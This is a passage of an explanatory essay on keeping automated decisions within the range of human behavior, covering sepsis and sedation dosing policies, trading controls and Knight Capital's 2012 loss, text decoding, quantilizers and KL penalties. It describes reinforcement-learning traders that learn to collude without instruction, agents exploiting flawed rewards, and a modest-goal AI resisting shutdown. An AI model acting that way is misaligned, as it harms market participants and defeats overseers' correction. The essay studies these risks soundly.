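The usual reason for excluding rare actions in medicine is that nobody can tell from the records whether they work. To evaluate a new policy without trying it, researchers look for past patients who happened to receive the treatment that the policy would have chosen. They give each patient i the weight

wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the product runs over all of the patient's treatment steps. Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action aₜ in the patient's condition sₜ, and μ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that clinicians would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. This method is called weighted importance sampling.

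The number of patients useful for evaluating a policy shrinks with every decision. Suppose the policy picks a single action at each of six decisions over 24 hours, and clinicians agree with it half the time. Only one patient in 64 would then have received the policy's treatment throughout. If clinicians agree 10% of the time, it is one in a million. If clinicians never took an action, there are no outcomes to average for it.

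Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, show how misleading the estimates become. They trained and tested sepsis treatment policies on 11,482 patients, with about 2,300 in each test set, and repeated this 50 times. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², approximates the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. The implied survival rates in the table are calculated from the scores.

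| Policy | Estimated score | Implied survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 86% | 2,297 |
| Most common action | 74.1 | 87% | 64 |
| Three most common actions | 75.1 | 88% | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 93% | 7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 84% | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 99% | 1.6 |

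By these estimates, choosing treatments at random would save 99% of patients. This absurd result arises because one or two patients carry nearly all the weight, and since about 86% of all patients survive, those one or two usually did too. The 95% estimate for deep Q-learning has the same problem, and would look like a breakthrough without the last column.

Other evaluation methods fit a model that predicts the outcome of each dose. They always produce an estimate, but for rarely used doses that estimate depends on how the model extrapolates. More data would only partly help, because the patients who receive extreme doses are usually the sickest. This makes those doses look more harmful in the records than they were, as with hard braking before a crash.

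In medicine, a limit drawn from clinicians' behavior marks the range of doses for which there is evidence. This justification doesn't apply to driving, where engineers can try unusual maneuvers on a test track. The lack of evidence outside that range is a good reason to keep an untested policy away from rare doses, though some of them may be better than the usual ones.

### Policies that stay close to clinicians

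Matsson and colleagues limit a treatment policy to what clinicians commonly prescribe. They fit a decision tree that groups similar patients and estimates how often clinicians chose each treatment in each group. The policy then selects from the k most common treatments in a patient's group, either in proportion to how often clinicians used them or by picking the one with the best recorded outcome. A small k limits the policy to what most clinicians do, including any bad habits they share.

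With k = 3 and clinicians' own proportions, the estimated score for sepsis was 75.1, compared with 71.6 for clinicians, on a reasonable effective sample of 629. The researchers also tested the method on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, where the most common treatment had an estimated advantage of 1.8 points on a scale of disease activity. Both gains could still be illusory, because patients with straightforward cases are more likely to receive the standard treatment and also more likely to do well. The method corrects for this only as far as the recorded measurements capture how ill each patient was.

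A fixed k also leaves out very different shares of clinicians' choices across patient groups. Three treatments might cover 95% of decisions for one group and 50% for another. To keep the percentile constant, a designer could instead add treatments for each group, starting with the most common, until they covered 95% of that group's decisions.

#### Sedation and pain relief

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, use a soft penalty. They trained policies on 47,144 intensive care stays to set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. Training minimizes

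−λQ(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖²,

where Q is the estimated benefit of the policy's doses π(s), a is the set of doses that clinicians gave, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty is quadratic and has no cut-off, so it applies to any departure from clinicians' doses.

The researchers had applied a true percentile limit earlier, when they cleaned the data. To remove implausible values, they deleted recorded doses above the 99th percentile (the top 1%), but only the top 0.05% of vital signs. Some of the deleted doses were surely typing errors, but others probably went to patients who had built up a tolerance to opioids. The policies were therefore trained without examples of patients who needed doses that high.

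One policy aimed only to reduce pain. The other also aimed to prevent deaths up to 30 days after discharge, and weighted mortality ten times as heavily as pain. On average, both policies stayed close to clinicians' doses. But patients whose treatment resembled the pain-only policy died slightly more often (correlation 0.119), while those whose treatment resembled the joint policy died less often (−0.316). For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy favored opioids, and the joint policy used fewer opioids and more propofol.

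Romero-Hernández and Camara conclude that a policy should take later survival into account. That is sensible, but the correlations only weakly support it. The joint policy departed further from clinicians' doses for patients with more illnesses. The doses given to the sickest patients therefore agreed poorly with the policy almost automatically, and these patients were also the most likely to die. The negative correlation could appear even if the joint policy's doses made no difference to survival. There is stronger evidence that two policies can both stay near clinicians' doses on average and still treat the sickest patients very differently.

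#### Geometric pessimism

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalizes decisions that are far from other recorded decisions. For each combination of patient condition and dose in the data, the software computes U, the average distance to the ten nearest combinations. It places a cut-off τ at the 30th percentile of these distances and changes the reward r to

r − λ · max(0, (U − τ)/σ),

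where σ is a measure of how widely the distances vary, and λ itself rises with the distance. This is a true percentile cut-off, and a remarkably strict one, since 70% of clinicians' own decisions fall beyond it. Only a soft penalty makes so low a cut-off workable. The distance also covers the patient and the dose together, so the method penalizes an ordinary dose for an unusual patient as well as an unusual dose for an ordinary one.

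Wanjari first tested the method on simulated robots, where a policy's actual performance can be measured. It raised the score of a hopping robot from 80 to 99 and made almost no difference for two others. In the sepsis data, the penalty reduced agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% overall but raised it from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last steps of treatment. Wanjari interprets that increase as a sign of safety, but matching clinicians in the last steps doesn't prove good care, because those steps include the treatment of patients who died.

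The evidence that the policy improves on clinicians is weaker still. It comes from the model's own estimates, in which the policy's actions scored slightly higher than the clinicians' (by 0.014) with the penalty and slightly lower (by 0.017) without it. The penalty lowers the value of clinicians' unusual decisions, so it may have produced part of this advantage.

#### When the records are distorted

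Staying close to the records offers no protection if processing has distorted them. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines the common practice of averaging records over fixed periods, such as the four-hour steps in the sepsis setup. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare it reviewed, 43 used data processed this way.

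In intensive care records, clinicians typically raised a patient's insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading, so both events usually fall in the same time period. Researchers pair each dose with readings from the period before, to keep the software from using readings taken after the dose. The high reading then appears to follow the increase in insulin that it caused. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs.

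They measured the consequences in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, where they could compare predictions with results. They trained three algorithms that imitate the recorded decisions or stay close to them. When trained on four-hour averages, all three did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Evaluation on the same averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. With the original timing, two of the algorithms beat the simulated clinician, and the predictions were reasonably accurate. Real records would be harder because they omit much of what a clinician sees at the bedside.

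### Tests on patients

Only three of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review included a prospective trial on people, and only one of those tested a drug dose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that trial, in which a learned policy guided insulin treatment for 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, and patients under hospital care might have improved anyway.

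Most work since then has remained retrospective. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) estimated that its insulin policy would outscore clinicians by 1.29 points in its main test. The estimated advantage fell to 0.39 in an external test of 649 patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also used past records to develop and check a policy for steroid doses.

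Sepsis software has begun to reach hospitals in a limited way. Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a trial registration, describes a two-stage study at two British hospital trusts. In the first stage, the AI Clinician runs without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. In the second, doctors see the recommendations and judge whether they are acceptable. In a related study, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, intensive care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. That study has 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. These studies can reveal obviously bad advice, but they are not designed to measure whether the system improves survival.

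*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes another test before deployment, for software used with ventilated patients. Clinicians try to tell the system's treatment recommendations from the decisions of real clinicians. A system that passes has stayed within what experts perceive as the human range. The test may catch strange combinations of treatments that a limit on each dose would allow, but it would also penalize a system for an unusual recommendation that was correct.

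The strongest trial evidence concerns insulin. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized trial by Ying and colleagues in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients whose doses came from a machine-learning system spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses came from senior endocrinologists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the system was about as good as the specialists and may have been slightly better. The trial compared software with doctors, so it could not show whether keeping a policy near clinicians' doses makes it safer. Testing that would require comparing the same policy with and without the limit, which researchers could do first in a simulator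 like the one Frost and colleagues used.

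## Trading: limits on prices, order sizes and order rates

Trading software can send thousands of orders before a person could read one, so firms and exchanges use other software to check the orders. US and EU rules require these checks. The rules set some of the limits and leave most of the others to firms. None of the main rules sets a limit at a percentile of human trading.

### The checks on an order

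In the United States, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders outside "appropriate price or size parameters" and orders that appear to be duplicates.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires similar checks and specifies them in more detail. Some apply before an order reaches the market. Afterwards, monitoring software must alert staff within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Surveillance software then searches the records for signs of market manipulation.

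| Control | What it checks | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The price of an order | The firm's choice |
| Maximum order value and size | "Uncommonly large" orders | The firm's choice |
| Message limit | How many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | The firm's choice |
| Execution throttle | How many times a strategy has repeated | The firm's choice |
| US credit or capital threshold | Total exposure of a customer or broker | The broker's judgment |
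| US price band | The price of a trade | A fixed percentage around a recent average |
| Surveillance alert | Signs of manipulation | The firm's choice, reviewed every year |

Firms can use past trading data to set their limits. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff of the SEC, the US markets regulator, describe setting a credit threshold as a matter of "reasonable business judgment" that takes account of the customer's finances and trading patterns. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to justify their settings with quantitative data and to count how often each control is triggered. It treats hard limits as compulsory and strongly recommends lower, soft limits as well, but firms choose the values of both. A firm could, but need not, set its soft limit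 at the 99th percentile of its own past orders.

None of these rules requires comparing a trader with other traders. Surveillance software could do this by flagging a trader who cancels more orders than 99% of colleagues, much as the opioid scorecard compares doctors. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten firms and found that most set pre-trade limits by type of algorithm and asset class. At some firms, a few employees already had to investigate a large volume of surveillance alerts, which leaves little capacity for more.

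A new algorithm has no trading record from which to compute a percentile. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) therefore requires firms to set limits on the algorithm before they use it, including limits on the number and value of its orders. The preamble recommends cautious limits.

### Fixed price bands

Price bands apply to the whole market instead of one firm's orders. The US exchanges proposed the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) system after the "flash crash" of May 2010. It prevents trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the limit is 5% above or below that average for large-company stocks above $3, 10% for most other stocks above $3, and 20% for those between $0.75 and $3. A large-company stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.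 Trading in a stock stops for five minutes if the best bid stays at the top of the band, or the best offer stays at the bottom, for 15 seconds.

These percentages are fixed, and only the price they apply to changes. How often a stock reaches a band depends on the stock and the year. In 2025, stocks priced above $3 and outside the large-company indexes made up 41% of the securities covered but about 65% of the trading pauses. There were 10,763 pauses across all securities that year, 22.5% more than in 2024 under the same bands.

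The committee saw no need to recalibrate, which is defensible because a band set at a percentile of recent price moves would have widened as markets became more volatile, allowing larger jumps just when investors most needed protection. The fixed band has a different weakness, because its center follows the price. A stock that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes stays only 2% or 3% below its recent average, so it never reaches a 5% band even though it loses 39% of its value in an hour.

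For overnight trading, the exchanges had to choose price bands before they had much data of their own. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the band runs from 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last substantial sale before 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher. The exchanges chose 20% because overnight trading venues already used it. They plan to propose a replacement after collecting data. Major exchanges scheduled the first session for December 6, according to ABC News's *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

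### A percentile cut-off in a volatile week

Suppose a firm does set an order-size limit at a percentile. Its software hedges stock options, buying or selling shares in proportion to each move in the share price. During a calm quarter of 63 trading days it sends 20,000 orders a day, and 99% of them are for 5,000 shares or fewer. With the cut-off at 5,000, about 200 orders a day exceed it. Suppose also that the probability of an order larger than x shares is

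P(X > x) = 0.01 · (5,000/x)³

for any x above 2,500. A cube is a realistic choice, since large stock price moves often become rarer at about that rate.

Price moves then double in size for a week, and so does every order. The share of orders above 5,000 is now 8%, which used to be the share above 2,500. The cut-off catches 1,600 orders a day, although the software is working correctly. A soft limit would give traders a needless warning for each of these orders, and a hard limit would stop the firm from placing its largest hedges when it most needs them.

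Recalculating the cut-off from the volatile week alone raises it to 10,000 shares. When the market calms down, only 25 orders a day exceed that, and a faulty order for 9,000 shares passes the check. If the firm uses a quarter in which one week out of 13 was volatile, the cut-off is about 5,800 shares. But 40% of the orders above it come from the volatile week, so the limit depends heavily on whether the quarter includes such a week.

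The heavy tail adds to the problem because order size alone cannot separate mistakes from rare but legitimate trades. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile raises the cut-off from 5,000 to about 10,800 shares, but it would rise only to about 6,400 if share price moves followed a bell curve. The largest legitimate order of the calm quarter would be for roughly 116,000 shares, against about 9,600 under the bell curve. Volatile days also tend to cluster, so the quarter's 1.26 million orders are far from independent.

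Actual markets shift by similar amounts. The LULD Plan Operating Committee measures quote volatility, the average change per second in the midpoint between the best bid and offer. For large-company stocks, a cut-off at 0.5 basis points (0.005%) would have flagged 2.8% of stock-days (one stock on one day) in 2024 and 5.6% in 2025. For leveraged funds, which multiply the daily moves of an index or stock, the share would have risen from 24% to 42%. Yet the number of large-company stock-days at 2.5 basis points or more fell from 28 to 10, so multiplying the old cut-offs by a single factor could not have corrected for both changes.

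A firm could instead divide each order's size by recent volatility. In the hedging example, this would raise the limit to 10,000 shares in the volatile week and lower it again afterwards. But a faulty algorithm can move prices, and its limit would then loosen as the damage grew. ESMA recommends that firms measure the market impact of their own orders during the day and update their controls accordingly. This would help them distinguish a volatile market from a malfunction.

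### Whose trading counts as normal

Few human professionals are left to serve as a reference population. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Percentiles of recent orders therefore mostly describe software, and the cut-off will rise if firms adopt more aggressive software, as speed limits can rise with drivers' speeds. Older records from trading floors describe people, but they come from a market with different costs and much slower trading. Individual investors still place their own orders, but these are usually too small to be a useful reference for a bank or a fund.

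Human behavior provides no useful range for trading speed. A person might enter an order every few seconds, but a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, may need to revise hundreds of prices within a fraction of a second when news arrives. If a limit based on human speed prevented this, the firm would protect itself by offering worse prices to everyone.

Limits on speed therefore have to be based on something else, such as the capacity of the computers involved. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, which Britain adopted from EU law, requires exchanges to cap the number of orders each member sends per second. ESMA expects firms to test that their systems can handle twice their busiest trading volume of the past six months. That figure is based on past trading, but it applies to system capacity and does not limit orders.

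Human records are more relevant to the decisions behind the orders, such as how much of a stock to buy, over how many days, and how large a loss to accept before stopping. A designer could compute percentiles for these decisions from fund managers' records. The resulting limits would let software trade quickly while keeping its total position within a range that people have managed before.

For trading signals generated by AI, ESMA instead expects firms to consider the full range of signals a system might produce, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI. This is sensible because a record of past orders covers only what the system has done so far. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change in behavior. A percentile recomputed after each recalibration could miss that change.

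### Knight Capital and the harm from many small orders

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that routed orders. The new code reused a flag that activated an obsolete function on that server. The function split each "parent" order into small "child" orders, but it no longer detected when the parent order was complete, so it kept sending child orders.

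The server turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares, an ordinary size, so no limit on the size of individual orders could have stopped them without also stopping most normal trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

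A limit on totals could have caught the error. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these positions, but had not linked it to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The Market Access Rule was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating it.

ESMA now expects firms to check the cumulative total of child orders against the parent order, in part to stop such loops. This limit needs no percentile, since an algorithm with an order to buy 1,000 shares should never buy 1,001. An execution throttle, which disables the function after a preset number of repetitions, would also have helped.

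### Traders that learn to collude

Checking each firm's totals does not catch harm caused by several firms that all stay within their limits. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which a few traders knew more than others about what an asset was worth. Each of these informed traders was a separate reinforcement-learning program that chose how much to trade and was rewarded for its profit. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody instructed them to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result.

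Dou, Goldstein and Ji measure collusion as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit of a perfect cartel. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full collusion.

The table compares what two traders gain in a simplified market when they compete and when they form a perfect cartel. Both know that a stock is worth 90 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent.

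| | Competition (Δ = 0) | Cartel (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought by each trader | 30,000 | 22,500 |
| Rise in price | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| Profit of each trader | $9,000 | $10,125 |
| Gap left between price and true value | 30 cents | 45 cents |

The two colluding traders place orders a quarter smaller than competitive ones, so a maximum order size would never catch them. Price bands would not detect the collusion either, because the price moves less than it should. People who sell to the two traders lose money, and everyone else sees a less accurate price.

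Either trader could earn about $11,400 once by buying 33,750 shares while the other held back. In the simulations, two mechanisms kept the programs from doing this. When there was little random trading, a program could infer from the price that another had traded too much, and it responded with a period of aggressive trading that made the extra profit not worthwhile. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs instead developed a shared bias toward small orders over time. After an unlucky loss on a large order, a program lowered its estimate for orders of that size and rarely tried them again, so the error remained, whereas after a lucky gain it repeated the order until the estimate came down.

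These results come from simple programs trained for a very long time in an unchanging market, so they show that such collusion is possible but not that it is common. Firms would find it hard to detect with their current controls. The European Commission's regulation requires a firm to cross-check suspicious activity against its own other trading, which cannot show what its competitors are doing. An exchange can compare all its members, but if most of them hold back, that behavior will look normal in the comparison.

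A supervisor with access to the programs could detect the first mechanism in a simulation by forcing one program to trade aggressively and watching whether the others retaliate. The second mechanism involves no retaliation, so the supervisor would have to compare the programs' profits with the profits expected under competition, which requires a reliable model of the market.

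## Text and open-ended tasks: limits on improbable behavior

A sentence has no measurement equivalent to braking force or daily dose. Limits on length or rude words would miss a short, polite threat. Similarly, an AI system running errands on a computer could cause harm through a series of ordinary clicks and emails. For such tasks, researchers limit how improbable the system's behavior can be under a model of what people would do. That probability reflects every feature of behavior the model has learned, including those nobody thought to measure.

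### How probable a text is

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it estimates the probability of each possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with the surprise, −ln P, which is measured in nats and adds up from token to token. A token with probability 1/2 adds 0.7 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9. If the model learned only by predicting human writing, a passage's surprise estimates how rarely people would write it. After further training with rewards, the model's surprise no longer gives this estimate, so designers keep a copy of the model from before that training, called the base model, for comparison.

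The simplest limit would forbid any passage whose probability is too low. It would exclude nonsense, but it could never exclude the most probable passage, which is also untypical of human writing. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet about 99% of real sequences have between 47 and 73 heads. The all-heads sequence has a surprise (negative log probability) of 51 nats, while those 99% have between 62 and 73 nats.

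Language has the same property. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared generated text with human text on likelihood, diversity and repetition, and concluded that choosing the most probable text is the wrong method for open-ended writing. According to *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), this method works better when the task leaves little freedom, as in translation.

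A percentile range for text needs both a lower and an upper limit on how surprising the text is, with the lower one excluding monotonous text. Both limits should depend on the kind of text, since a contract is more predictable than a poem. Neither limit measures harm, because an insult in common words can be more probable than a compliment in rare ones. Software that flags predictable text as machine-written also often wrongly flags the work of non-native writers.

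### Cutting the tail one token at a time

In practice, most systems limit each token instead of the whole passage, because language models give every token in their vocabulary some probability, even tokens that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes this flaw to the final step of the probability calculation. If the nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A single bad token can spoil the rest of the passage, because the model continues from it.

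One remedy, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens. It excludes a large share of human choices in some contexts and hardly any in others, as would a sepsis policy that always considers the three most common treatments. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose that after "She poured the" a model gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 30%, "milk" 12%, and thousands of other tokens 8% in total. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps the three drinks and rescales their probabilities to 54%, 33% and 13%.

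Top-p sets a hard limit at a percentile of the model's predictions, not of recorded human choices. Human writing often crosses this limit. If it excluded exactly 5% of what people write at each step, only about one in 30,000 human passages of 200 tokens would stay within it throughout. The limit does little harm when software is generating text, since readers rarely miss an unusual word, but it would be a very poor test of whether a person wrote something.

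Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* why discarding improbable tokens works so well. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in real human text. Roughly, if the model's errors are small enough, a high estimate for a token cannot be entirely due to error. They also propose a method that needs no threshold. A model's output layer has too few dimensions to represent every possible distribution over its vocabulary, and the errors this causes have a known form, which lets the method identify some improbable tokens as genuine. People preferred its output to that of threshold methods, and it scored better on automatic measures, at least when the software stayed close to the most probable text. However, a nonzero probability in human text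 does not make a token safe, because people also write threats.

Top-p always keeps the most probable token, so it does nothing to prevent monotony. Typical sampling can remove the most probable tokens as well as the least probable. It calculates the average surprise of the next token, ranks tokens by how close their surprise is to that average, and keeps the closest until their probabilities add up to a threshold. Suppose one token has a probability of 30% and 70 others have 1% each. The average surprise is 3.6 nats, compared with 1.2 for the common token and 4.6 for each rare one. At a threshold of 0.7, typical sampling keeps all 70 rare tokens and drops the common one, whereas top-p keeps the common token and 40 of the rare ones.

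This is the closest text generation comes to an envelope with lower and upper cut-offs. Oddly, it means the software can never write the word that people would choose most often at that point.

### Quantilizers

These methods control a system's wording, but a system with a goal also has to decide what to do. The standard model of such a system is a maximizer, which takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, however strange. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The announcement summarizes a paper by Jessica Taylor, presented in 2016, that proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to the maximizer.

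A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, such as the probabilities with which people would take each action, a utility function U, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the most useful ones until their total probability under D reaches q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to D. Its probability of taking an action a is therefore

Q(a) = D(a)/q

for the actions it keeps, and zero for the rest. (An action that straddles the boundary gets only the remaining probability.) With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among things people might do.

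The safety guarantee follows in one line. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm an action causes, and c is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm people would cause. If people cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most 1% of the time. It reaches that bound only if every disastrous action ranks among the most useful 1%. If an action's usefulness is unrelated to whether it causes a disaster, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

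This argument is useful because it doesn't require knowing c. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best strategy is to raise the probability of the top-ranked actions by that full factor.

A designer can get the same bound simply by drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and taking the best. The chance that a particular action appears among the 100 draws is at most 100 times its base probability, so this is about as safe as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

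#### How a quantilizer differs from an envelope

A quantilizer and an envelope based on the same records can lead to opposite behavior. If a delivery car's utility function rewards early arrival, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws only from the fastest 1% of human trips. An envelope that caps average speed at the 99th percentile forbids exactly those trips and allows all the others. If the fastest trips are also the dangerous ones, the quantilizer could crash up to 100 times as often as people do.

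An envelope has the opposite weakness, because it lets a system always do something that only one person in a million does, as long as the measured quantities stay within their cut-offs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do the same thing with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Envelopes are therefore suited to preventing harms that designers can foresee and measure, while quantilizers offer some protection against other harms.

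Designers could remove the known dangerous tail from the base distribution before quantilizing. If this removes 1% of human behavior, the bound on every other harm rises only from 1/q to 1/(0.99q).

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

The bound applies to a single choice and grows exponentially over a series of choices. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10^10 times as likely. For example, a fraud might require ten steps, each of which one clerk in ten would do for innocent reasons. If the steps are independent, a clerk would do all ten in one case in ten billion. A quantilizer whose utility function favors each step could do all ten every time.

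This problem doesn't arise when each decision causes its own separate harm, as with ten unrelated purchases. The expected total harm is then still at most ten times the human total. A designer can also avoid the problem by sampling complete ten-step plans and choosing from the most useful tenth. But a plan from the top tenth is usually only a little better than an ordinary human plan, so this approach loses most of the benefit.

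The base distribution must also be safe. If people cause a disaster once in 50 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 offers no guarantee against one. A language model trained on the internet has learned from fraudsters and fictional villains as well as careful professionals. Asking the model for the work of a brilliant and honest expert may help, but many dishonest people also describe themselves that way.

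*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. If I averages at least −k in human demonstrations and is never positive, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average U minus k/q. The guarantee fails if hidden benefits (positive I) can be arbitrarily large. Suppose half of human actions bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half bring a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average zero, so human behavior looks harmless, but a quantilizer may select only from the harmful half. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

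Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, giving each one a flawed reward.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Rewarded for | Intended goal | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
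| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat these agents in every task, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. Carey summarizes the results as quantilization outperforming the baselines, which suggests stronger support than they provide. Pinball, where quantilizers did not clearly beat imitation, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing result, because a quantilizer that learns from the best tenth of 380 games has only 38 to imitate.

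### Objections to quantilizers

Some AI safety researchers have argued in online discussions that quantilizers are too weak to be useful. They argue that if only one human proposal in a million would solve a problem, q has to be about one in a million. If one human proposal in 10,000 would cause a disaster, the quantilizer's bound on risk then gives no protection. One critic adds that choosing the best of 1,000 plans is about ten bits of selection, so a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer limited to very short instructions.

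That is a fair measure of how hard a quantilizer searches, but it ignores which options the quantilizer searches through. Ten bits of selection among plans that people would make is safer than ten bits among all possible computer programs. The objection about hard problems is more serious, and the only convincing reply I know of is that many useful tasks require only slightly better work than people already do.

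A second criticism is that modest aims can also be dangerous. A system that needs only a few trillion paperclips may still resist people who want to switch it off. A quantilizer would resist at most 1/q times as often as the people in its base distribution, but this limit is reassuring only if those people rarely resist. Most people defend themselves when threatened, so records of human behavior may be a poor guide here.

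Human behavior also changes. MIRI argued in 2015 that a quantilizer would not hand its task to a maximizer if such delegation were very rare in the base distribution. Office workers now delegate tasks to AI agents every day, so delegation would be common in a base distribution recorded today.

A more theoretical worry is that a more capable agent might remove its own randomness, since an agent that can identify the most useful action seems to have no reason to draw one at random. The post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues that an agent can consistently keep its randomness, which makes sense if it judges its options by the worst case. If 100 equally common human actions have an average hidden harm of 1 unit, all 100 units could belong to the action that looks best, so choosing it risks a loss of 100. Drawing at random from the ten best-looking actions risks an expected loss of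 only 10. The agent will therefore randomize unless the best-looking action looks at least 90 units better than the average of the top ten.

*Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models have made part of it practical, since software can easily draw 100 answers and rank them. Finding a base distribution that is reliable over a long series of actions is still difficult.

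### The KL penalty

Developers of language models more often use a soft limit. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high predicted rewards. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y and π₀(y) is the base model's. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under this objective:

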